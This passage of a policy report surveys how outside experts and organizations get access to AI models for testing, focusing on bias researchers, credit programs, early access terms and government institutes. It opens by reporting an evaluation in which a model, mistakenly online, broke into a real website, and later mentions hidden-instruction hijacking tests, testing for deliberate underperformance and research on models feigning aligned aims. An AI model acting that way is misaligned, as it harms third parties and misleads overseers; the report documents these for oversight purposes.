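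Irregular meant to run its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. Irregular paused the evaluations and reported related incidents to other developers. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

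OpenAI promised that in the following weeks it would review its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how it identifies riskier tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects evaluators to do about isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. OpenAI also said it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation, and planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers.

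Stricter rules of this kind are sensible, but they could make evaluators' privacy harder to protect. A developer that monitors a test closely enough to stop a dangerous action can also see the evaluator's questions and methods. A neutral monitor or evaluators' own systems for stopping a test could reduce this conflict. OpenAI's list of subjects for the review did not include how long evaluators get with a model or OpenAI's right to approve what they publish.

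## Early access for individual experts

Experts who work alone or in small university groups usually have no contract like METR's or SecureBio's. Their best-documented ways to test an unreleased model are two OpenAI programs. In one, OpenAI pays experts to look for problems in areas it has chosen. The other let researchers bring their own questions and accepted applications for about three weeks in the winter of 2024–25.

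### The Red Teaming Network

OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in 2023 to have a standing pool of outside experts instead of recruiting new ones before each major launch. People anywhere in the world could apply until December 1 of that year, with or without AI experience. The qualities OpenAI looked for included expertise in a relevant field, a lack of conflicts of interest, fluency in more than one language, and coming from an underrepresented group.

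OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including "Fairness and Bias," child safety, political use, law and sociology, as well as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. On paper, this made the network much more open to people who study social harms than the US institute's agreements or OpenAI's contracts with private evaluators.

OpenAI chose which members to call on for each project, and could ask them to test either a new model or one already on sale. A member might contribute as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid members for their time on projects. They worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI warned that the work might stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their other research.

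OpenAI's internal teams also usually set the initial priorities for testing, because they know the model and have seen the early results, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Outside testers can then narrow or widen the list. One of the paper's sample questions is whether a model shows bias by race or religion when someone uses it to decide on hiring, access to education or credit. For GPT-4, OpenAI put the natural sciences, autonomous behavior and cybersecurity first, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and with bias in how images represent people.

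### What the testers of GPT-4o found

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, could hold spoken conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers examined it in four phases between early March and late June of that year. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The fields of expertise they reported match the network's list exactly, so many of them were probably members.

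| Phase | Testers | Version tested | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safety measures | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Longer exchanges in real time |

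OpenAI released the text version in May, so in the last weeks the testers had early access only to the voice features. METR and Apollo Research tested after the text launch. The individual experts therefore started well before the specialist organizations, which is unusual.

In one of several findings about bias, testers heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent. OpenAI acknowledged that this might raise concerns about bias toward certain accents and languages, but listed it among the problems whose remedies were at an early stage or still in development.

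The testers also looked at what the model would infer about people from their voices. A user might play a recording and ask how intelligent the speaker was, and any answer would be a guess that could easily follow a stereotype. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such questions and to hedge its answers to questions a voice can help answer, such as where an accent comes from. In OpenAI's own test, the share of correct responses rose from 60% for an early version to 84% for the released one.

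OpenAI then checked whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. It compared its three stock voices with 27 voices from a wide range of countries, and found that the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the second group. All 27 samples were in English, so the result doesn't show how well the model understood people speaking other languages. Ahmad and colleagues credit the variety of accents in the testers' recordings with helping OpenAI build evaluations of this kind.

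The model also occasionally began to imitate the user's voice, which created a risk of impersonation. OpenAI added a classifier that ends the conversation if the model departs from its approved voices. The company conceded that this might cut off conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary. A bias tester would want to measure whether the fix gives those users a worse service.

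The GPT-4o exercise is good evidence that OpenAI acts on some of what individual testers find, including findings about bias. It is weaker evidence of how often OpenAI does so, because OpenAI chose which findings to describe and the testers had signed nondisclosure agreements.

### Whether the network still runs

After applications closed in 2023, OpenAI wrote that it might reopen them "in the near future." In November 2026, the network's page still listed December 1, 2023, as the closing date. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure from April 2025, still describes the network as part of the company's current testing. In a November 2025 post about outside testing, OpenAI referred only to "structured red teaming efforts," without naming the network.

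OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions outside jailbreak testing and human red-teaming. It also gives results from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, which tried to hijack Astra through hidden instructions. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of test uses a library of 1,810 prepared attacks, so a sociologist or a linguist could contribute little to it. OpenAI may still call on such people for other parts of its testing, but it is unclear whether the network still exists in its original form, and there has been no announced way for newcomers to join since 2023.

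### The call of December 2024

OpenAI tried a more open approach in December 2024, when *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by January 10, 2025, to work with the company's next frontier models. OpenAI suggested that researchers build evaluations of capabilities with serious safety or security implications, or create controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause significant harm, preferably in ways that were impossible with models already in wide use.

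OpenAI gave three existing studies as examples. One compared AI agents with human experts at AI research, another tested models for scheming, and the third, AgentHarm, measured how harmful AI agents could be. None was about bias, so although OpenAI called the program flexible and a discrimination researcher could have applied, they would have had to argue that their subject belonged with these examples.

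OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (December 20, 2024) allowed participants to use the models only for safety research. Participants could not share their access or use the models' answers to train other models. OpenAI could review prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw any feature without notice. Participants did not have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any they gave without restriction.

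These terms do not require OpenAI's approval before publication, so they are much more favorable to a researcher than the contract excerpts OpenAI has published for private evaluators. OpenAI's general business terms also applied and may have added restrictions. The early access terms do not mention payment, a minimum period of access or a version of the model without safeguards.

*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one team used this access. Researchers from the Spanish universities of Mondragon and Seville tested an early version of the model between January 21 and 29, 2025. They used ASTRAL, a tool they had built in which one language model writes unsafe requests and another judges the answers. They sent o3-mini 10,080 requests, spread evenly over 14 categories of harm, and varied the style and the means of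 persuasion. Some requests drew on that month's news.

The team confirmed 87 unsafe answers, of which 33 were about controversial topics and politics and only one was about discrimination and stereotypes. These counts are little help in judging bias in the sense of unequal treatment, because the tool checks whether a model will produce objectionable material on request. A model could refuse every such request and still score job applicants differently according to their names.

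The total of 87 is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of the requests, about 45%, as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these as safe, but they could not switch the filter off and did not know whether the public version would have it. They recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked requests if the public version lacked the filter. They may also have missed some failures, because they checked by hand only the answers that the automatic judge had marked as unsafe or uncertain.

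Even the results of the manual checks depended on who did them. In one answer, o3-mini gave arguments for civilians using firearms, and Arrieta and colleagues noted that people in Spain would generally find this less acceptable than people in some other countries. Such differences are a practical reason to recruit testers from many places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, two days after the tests ended, so the team's results probably came too late to change the model before launch. The researchers published the same month and could choose their own comparisons. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used the same tool, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to almost 12% of 1,260 unsafe requests, and concluded that o3-mini was much safer. The result favored OpenAI, but its early access terms would also have let the researchers publish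 an unfavorable one.

### Later programs

The call seems to have been a single round, since OpenAI's page for it still showed the January 2025 deadline and no later one in July 2026. The nearest successor for individuals is a pilot fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and its priorities include ethics and safety evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows get a stipend, computing resources and mentoring, and that social scientists can apply. Fellows also get API credits but no access to internal systems, so the fellowship probably does not include unreleased models.

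OpenAI's deepest new access goes to organizations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. In November it announced that staff from four safety and research organizations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and tools. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who considers the assessors' access very narrow, partly because they cannot read the company's internal messages. Even so, this access is far more than any program has publicly offered to someone who doesn't work for such an organization.

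### Invitations from other developers

It is harder to tell to what extent Anthropic, Google and Meta invite individual specialists in elections, child safety or discrimination. Ahmad and colleagues cite published accounts of red-teaming by Anthropic and Google, but a description of a company's methods does not show that it invites applications. In 2023, Google and Meta were among the companies that promised the White House they would use independent experts and look for bias, but they did not promise to take applications or name the experts they chose. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had individual chemists and biologists work with the model in trials where Anthropic set the task.

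### Being hired to probe and being free to study

Suppose a sociologist suspects that a new model marks down job applicants with Nigerian names. If OpenAI hires her as a red-teamer, she will usually record her findings in a set format, with each prompt and answer, the type of problem and a rating of how serious it is. OpenAI's staff, not the sociologist, then decide whether an existing policy covers the problem and, if none does, whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

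This format works better for problems that one example can demonstrate, such as a model speaking a language with the wrong accent. To test for bias against Nigerian applicants, the sociologist would need hundreds of matched applications, because one low score is almost no evidence. That would require API access and more than a few hours. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI has given testers API access in some campaigns, so a red-teamer could do this work if the company wanted it done.

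OpenAI has also given experts more freedom in how they test a model, while deciding for itself what it wanted to learn from them. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that the Spanish team never got. The specialists then scored in a survey how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

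If the sociologist studies the model independently, she chooses the question, the sample and the standard of fairness, and can publish a result the company dislikes. She may also have to find her own funding, work with the filters on and accept that OpenAI can cut off her access. OpenAI has no duty to act on what she finds. A paid tester's work can have a more lasting effect inside the company. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' prompts as seeds for a much larger set of automated tests, which it could easily run again.

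Developers have fair reasons to keep some control. A tester who publishes a new jailbreak may help criminals, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives the few people chosen an unfair lead in research or business. They also warn that repeated contact with harmful material can harm testers psychologically, especially those from marginalized groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. But publishing a table of hiring scores would hardly help criminals. Admitting more people would reduce the unfair lead, and a company can pay and support testers without choosing their questions.

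## Credit programs for academic researchers

Most academics who study commercial models do so after release, through the same API as paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a program that covers some of the cost with API credits, which are prepaid use of their models. The credits do not include early access, but researchers can apply for them even if they have not been invited to test an unreleased model.

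### The terms of the two programs

The table gives the main terms as of mid-2026, from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in "rare special cases" |
| Models | Any public model | Standard public models |
| Subjects | Responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
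| Review | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Exemption from the usage policy | None | None through the program |

The programs differ most in the subjects they support. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* page lists "Fairness & representation" as an area of interest, and another area includes the impact of AI on different groups of people. The work of the sociologist studying bias against Nigerian job applicants would easily fit these areas. OpenAI also accepts proposals on unlisted questions.

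She would have more trouble at Anthropic, which limits its credits to safety and alignment. She could argue that discrimination is a safety problem, but Anthropic can reject an application for any reason. It does not explain its decisions or notify unsuccessful applicants. The company says it receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, which makes individual explanations impractical. But an applicant who gets no answer can't tell whether to change her method or give up on the subject. Anthropic suggests that researchers in other fields buy credits.

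OpenAI accepts applications from researchers at universities and other research organizations, and from nonprofits that conduct research, so a civil rights group with its own researchers could qualify. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that European law, by contrast, defines a research organization by its primary goal. That definition can exclude groups that also campaign, as groups studying the social effects of technology often do.

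OpenAI reviews applications quarterly, which is slow compared with how often it releases models. A researcher who applied on July 9, 2026, the day GPT-5.6 became generally available, would have waited until September for a review, then another four to six weeks after that round ended for her credits. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. She could have used the credits on the newer model, but businesses would have been using it for weeks. OpenAI also ties credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who changes universities has to apply again.

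Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's credit program includes unreleased models. Anthropic says it reserves these for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" and does not say how to apply for one. OpenAI offered safety researchers early access through a call for applications in December 2024, but that call was separate from its credit program.

### Freedom to publish

OpenAI welcomes research on its API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, especially work that helps people understand "safety or bias problems in our models." It does not ask to approve papers. An older version of the policy, archived by ToS;DR, a project that tracks terms of service, invited researchers to notify OpenAI before publishing but did not require it. OpenAI has since removed the invitation and still does not require notice. It asks researchers to report security problems immediately and says it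 may act to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse.

Researchers with credits are much freer to publish than private evaluators under contract with OpenAI, who need its written approval. But the researchers start later and work with the model's safeguards on.

One part of the policy could still cause trouble for a bias researcher. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the policy part of the customer's contract, and its social media section tells users not to share content that "may offend others." The research section has no such limit. Read literally, the policy lets a researcher print a model's racist answer in a paper but not post it online to publicize the paper. OpenAI seems unlikely to enforce that reading. It seems not to have revised the policy thoroughly for some time, since the policy still offers sample wording for authors who write with GPT-3, a model from 2020.

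### When research breaks the usage policy

The usage policy is a more serious obstacle. A test that changes only the name on a job application rarely breaks any rule, because the prompts are ordinary. But a researcher who wants to know how easily a model produces slurs, or which stereotypes it attaches to a religion, has to ask for them, perhaps thousands of times. If the model refuses, she may reword the prompt to get past the refusal. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards."

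Anthropic acts when an organization's rate of violations reaches a threshold that its program page does not specify. A rate is a particularly awkward measure for this kind of research because nearly every prompt in a study of slurs could count as a violation, whereas a business might send only a few abusive prompts among a million harmless ones. Anthropic also advises research programs with many members to share one organization account. If it suspended that account because of the slur study, colleagues working on something harmless could lose access too.

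OpenAI may warn researchers or suspend their access, and they can appeal if they believe it did so in error. But a researcher who deliberately got a model to produce slurs did what the policy prohibits, so her appeal would depend on whether OpenAI accepted her purpose as an excuse. The program's terms do not promise that it will, and her credits' expiry date would not change while she appealed.

Harrington and Vermeulen, in a study for the consultancy AWO, write that a developer watching its traffic can't tell a safety researcher from a malicious user, so a blanket exemption for anyone who claimed to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. They found that enforcement seemed fairly rare in 2024, but cited earlier work showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had closed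 several accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its model would copy protected works.

Even rare suspensions can discourage researchers, especially those who can't risk losing months of work. Some also worry about being sued or prosecuted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Harrington and Vermeulen think someone who sends offensive prompts through an account she is allowed to use has arguably only broken her contract. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, but it remained unclear how the law applied to such research. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection to people who looked for security flaws in good faith. It was uncertain whether any developer's promise covered research on harmful or biased answers.

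Filters can also spoil a study without any suspension. In the Spanish team's test of o3-mini, they blocked many of the requests. If that happened in a study of stereotypes, a biased model could appear unbiased.

Developers have relaxed their rules for supervised testing. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through interfaces that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organizers used secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting flaws.

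### The exemption for close collaborators

Anthropic offers some researchers an exemption. Someone already "collaborating closely" with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If Anthropic approves, it labels the researcher's account as approved. It directs people who study jailbreaks to its bug bounty, which rewards them for finding ways around its safeguards. The bounty is of little use to researchers who want to measure how often a model produces stereotypes when nobody is attacking it.

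The exemption for collaborators is sensible because an employee who knows the work can vouch for it, but it also favors people the company already knows. A sociologist who has published harsh criticism of Anthropic is less likely to have a friend there, though her research may be just as legitimate. A close relationship can even lead to employee-level access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) gives the example of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organization, who received such access at Anthropic in 2024. His access led to a well-known paper on models that pretend to share their developer's aims.

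Harrington and Vermeulen discuss two fairer ways to identify legitimate researchers. A researcher could register her plan, so that the developer could compare any flagged prompts with it before suspending her. Or a developer could give universities and other organizations access keys to distribute, and hold the organizations responsible for misuse. The sociologist would then need her university, rather than an Anthropic employee, to vouch for her. Someone at a small advocacy group would still need an organization willing to take that responsibility.

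### Free tools for scientists

In 2026 both companies began much larger programs for academics who want to use AI in their research. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced the first, which promised 100,000 researchers free access to the company's best public models through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) dates the launch to July 29. Each researcher could invite four collaborators. The trade publication R&D World described the program as an addition to the Researcher Access Program.

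The offer has since become less generous. Under the November terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a successful applicant gets three seats on the Plus plan for up to 12 months, one for the researcher and two for collaborators. Earlier recipients keep what OpenAI gave them. Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics or computer science within the past three years.

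A computer scientist who studies fairness could therefore apply, while a sociologist or a legal scholar asking the same question probably could not. OpenAI's list of fields favors some disciplines over others, although the company wrote in July that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention." The exclusion may not matter much to a bias researcher. A ChatGPT seat is convenient for reading papers, writing code, or checking by hand how the public application behaves, but she would still need the API for a large experiment.

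Anthropic followed in August with *Expanding support for scientists*, which offered 10,000 subscription seats for one year, free at the standard level and $15 a month for higher usage limits. Heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit research institutions can register and then add their researchers. Scientists who need more can apply to the AI for Science program for up to $50,000 in API credits per project. Under the program's February 2026 rules, Anthropic chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion."

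The maximum grant for a science project is 50 times the standard grant for studying the safety of Anthropic's own models. Heavy computation may justify much of the difference, since designing proteins can take far more model time than scoring job applications. But some safety experiments are also expensive, and Anthropic says larger grants for them are rare.

Anthropic is also developing special access for biologists, since its Fable models block their professional queries. It is working with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos models for research, and had enrolled the first participants by August. It therefore has a way to vet academics for access to a restricted model. These scientists will use the model to study biology, but a similar process could in principle admit researchers who want to study the model itself.

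### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the national research resource

Harrington and Vermeulen compared developers in 2024 and found no Google program that gave researchers API credits. Google did publish the weights of some smaller models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as smaller models with published weights, and described Meta's frontier model as open too.

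A researcher who downloads a model's weights can run it without credits and without worrying that the developer will suspend her account. She can keep the same version for as long as she likes, which makes it easier for others to repeat her work. But she has to pay for the computers, and her results may not apply to the developer's other models. For example, a finding about Gemma is weak evidence about Gemini, the much larger model that Google offers to the public.

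US researchers could also apply to the National Science Foundation for computing power and model access donated by companies, through a pilot program called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). By August 2024 Microsoft had donated $20 million in computing credits and access to models including GPT-4. OpenAI had donated $1.25 million in API credits for work on safety, evaluation and effects on society, enough for 1,250 grants of $1,000, the largest grant in its own program.

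Anthropic also donated credits to the NAIRR pilot, but not for research on model safety, which its own program supports. A donor could evidently restrict the subject of research even when a public agency ran the application process. Researchers benefited because they did not have to ask a company for permission to study its model. These arrangements date from 2024, and the pilot's terms and donors may have changed since.

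### Who chooses the researchers

AWO's study covered six developers and drew on public documents and interviews with researchers, most of them conducted in March and April 2024. Its main conclusion was that developers acted as gatekeepers. They could favor research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less, and their selection processes were often opaque. When they involved outsiders before release, they mostly chose topics they already considered risky. Harrington and Vermeulen also cited a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programs. This is weak evidence of favoritism, but applicants had little other information about how participants were chosen.

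Some of the details are out of date. Inflection is no longer a leading model developer, and the UK and US institutes have since gained much more access. But developers still choose who receives credits, and Anthropic now openly offers its collaborators an exemption that other researchers can't request.

The study proposed that an independent body, such as a public research agency, should choose researchers for both credits and early access. It questioned whether a voluntary version would be enough, since developers had been reluctant to work even with the UK institute. It cited the European Union's Digital Services Act as an example to follow. The act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, which can refuse only if they don't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Under a similar law for AI models, developers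 would no longer choose the researchers, although they would probably argue that an unreleased model is entirely confidential.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Microsoft declined to take part and received no score.

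Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency had deteriorated. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the comparison between years is rough. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter, so some of the decline must come from a harder test.

OpenAI scored zero for its o3 model on all three questions about outside access to models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* acknowledges that OpenAI had disclosed the size of its research credits and the quarterly review, but the assessors withheld the point because they found no clear selection criteria or policy on when applicants would get a decision. OpenAI's 2026 FAQ covers some of this. According to the FAQ, reviewers consider how relevant a proposal is and whether the applicant and institution are genuine, and applicants will get an email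 after the review.

The question about specialized access, which includes early access, covers the approximate number of recipients in universities, industry, nonprofits and governments. OpenAI had named several early testers of o3, including the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo Research, but it gave no totals. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell what share of early testers come from universities or whether that share is rising.

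Assessors also took a point off OpenAI for not disclosing the terms on which outsiders tested o3 before release, or any payments involved. OpenAI answered part of that criticism in November 2025, a few months after the initial scoring, by publishing excerpts from its contracts.

The index measures what companies disclose, not how much access they give. On the question about research credits, a company would earn the point by stating that it gives researchers none, while OpenAI, which gives them credits, scored zero.

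## Who tests models for bias, and with what access

Anyone with an account can test a released model for bias. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers leave bias researchers out of testing before release, because developers rarely publish full lists of early testers and many testers sign nondisclosure agreements. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from governments' stated priorities, the testers whose names are public, and a large study of who reports on models' social effects.

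### The British institute's remit

When Rishi Sunak set up the British institute in 2023, he said its work would include "social harms like bias and misinformation," according to The Independent. A later government dropped that part of the remit on February 14, 2025, announcing in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the renamed AI Security Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech."

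Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted the institute to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe. The government also hoped the change would raise public confidence in AI, speed up its adoption and help the economy grow. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the same security reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government added that models might become dangerous even without a malicious user. These reasons support more work on security but don't explain who should test for bias instead, and the government named no other body in the press release to take over that work.

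Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change." Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start," which is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised. But both remarks fit the institute's 2024 joint tests with its US counterpart, which covered hacking, biology and software. Bias had probably been a larger part of the institute's stated purpose than of its model testing.

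Critics still thought the change mattered. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned," according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the rebranding "disappointing," UKTN (2025) reported. The rebranded institute has had some of the deepest early access of any outside tester, so a researcher might once have hoped to measure bias in an unreleased model by joining its staff or working in partnership with it. The new remit makes such work unlikely, though it doesn't forbid it.

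### Two meanings of bias in US policy

American officials still talk about bias, but they now usually mean ideological bias rather than unfairness. In 2023, when NIST invited organizations to join a consortium connected with its new AI institute, it listed "AI Fairness" among the kinds of expertise it wanted. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April 2025, President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. The institute's new mandate, issued that June, did not mention either kind of bias among the risks to test for.

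On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which bars federal agencies from contracting for chatbots that display partisan bias. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the order defines such bias to include diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism." The administration also planned to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidelines on AI safety. Trump said in a speech that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025).

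That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, set out how agencies should apply the order. Any language model an agency buys must meet two principles. Truth-seeking requires factual accuracy and an admission of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. New contracts must include terms on both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

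The vendor supplies most of the evidence. An agency must ask for four things: the usage policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. It may also request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought doesn't require outside testing or publication of what the vendor provides, and he advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies have begun to apply it, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing guidance in May. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

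This policy gives developers a commercial reason to test for political slant, but it does little for researchers who study discrimination. Suppose a model gives lower scores to job applicants with Nigerian names, though nobody at the company intended it. The model might not violate the neutrality principle, which covers judgments that developers encode on purpose. A developer that corrected the scores might even worry that an agency would treat the correction as an ideological judgment, given how the executive order defines bias. No agency is known to have read the rules that way, but the risk could make companies reluctant to draw attention to such work.

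### What members of the US consortium got

NIST's consortium brought civil-society groups closer to the US institute than any other arrangement has. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST's call for members, opened it to every organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST wanted a "broad human-centered focus" with guardrails "informed by community stakeholders." TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* reported that more than 600 organizations expressed interest and NIST chose 200. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft joined, as did nonprofits such as the Federation of American Scientists, which announced its membership on its website. NIST published welcoming statements from members including METR and AIandYou, a nonprofit that promotes public understanding of AI.

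Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside organization. The call for members mostly describes what they would contribute and does not promise them access to any model. NIST hoped that contributions would include models, and one of the consortium's tasks was to make testing environments available, so a developer could have supplied a model for a joint project but did not have to. The memoranda that NIST announced in August 2024 set up access to major new models for the institute itself. A civil-society group could therefore belong to the same consortium as OpenAI without gaining any access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

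FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium grew to about 280 members, but that NIST has shared no public records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without such records, it is hard to rule out that some members got more access.

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. In 2023, NIST described the group's purpose as finding ways of measuring AI that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI." In the new notice, NIST (2026) wants those measurements to promote "the development and use of AI."

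One of the six new task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its goal is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its listed problems are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not unequal treatment of groups of people. Two other task groups may be more useful to a bias researcher. One is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts, and the other is writing templates for documenting models, which could include a standard way to report bias tests.

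Only legal entities can join NIST's AI consortium, so independent researchers cannot, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026. NIST screens every applicant, and a member's agreement must name each person who takes part. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in wording that NIST has written, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. These last two rules appear under a question about publicity, so they probably don't cover a member's separate research, but a civil rights group that campaigns on AI might still hesitate to accept them.

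In December 2025 the US institute also planned to recruit experts, partly through guest researcher positions and collaborations with nonprofits, ExecutiveGov reported. It is also working with OpenMined, a privacy software developer, on ways to test models that their owners cannot share, according to a separate ExecutiveGov article. Either route could in principle support a study of bias, but the institute chooses what to study, and the recruitment plan was meant to help it carry out the administration's AI Action Plan.

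### The outside testers with public names

Developers name some of the organizations that test their models around the time of launch, and some testers publish their own reports. The following table, which is not exhaustive, lists organizations publicly connected with four 2026 models and the subjects they tested.

| Model | Outside tester | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Deloitte | Biological weapons |
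| Claude Mythos 5 | UK institute | Hacking, strength of safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Ability to work without human help |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Deliberate underperformance on tests |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biological risks |
| GPT-5.5 | UK institute | Strength of safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Ability to work without human help |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Biological risks |
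| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Hijacking through hidden instructions |

These nine entries involve six organizations, and bias is not among the subjects. The British institute also tested Astra in the week of its release, but probably not for bias, given its remit. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, so developers do not exclude organizations merely for being outside government, industry and universities, and the subject an organization works on seems to matter more.

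The clearest case of outsiders testing for bias before release involves individuals, whom a count of organizations misses. The red-teamers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o found signs of bias in its voice features before the public had them. The Spanish team's early tests of o3-mini also covered discrimination, though not unequal treatment. There seems to be no comparably documented case of a civil rights or community organization measuring bias in an unreleased commercial model, though one may have done so under a nondisclosure agreement.

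### What 186 release reports contain on bias

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who evaluates models for bias. The study, by a coalition of researchers who work on evaluation methods, compares what developers publish when they release a model with what developers and outsiders publish later.

The team built its list of models from sources including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a popular public leaderboard and a report on AI safety in China. Between July and October 2025, it searched developers' websites for model cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases, and collected 186 release reports. It then collected 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. To find outside papers, the team used a search tool with terms such as "bias" and "stereotype," and kept peer-reviewed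 work. It added leaderboards and some papers its members already knew.

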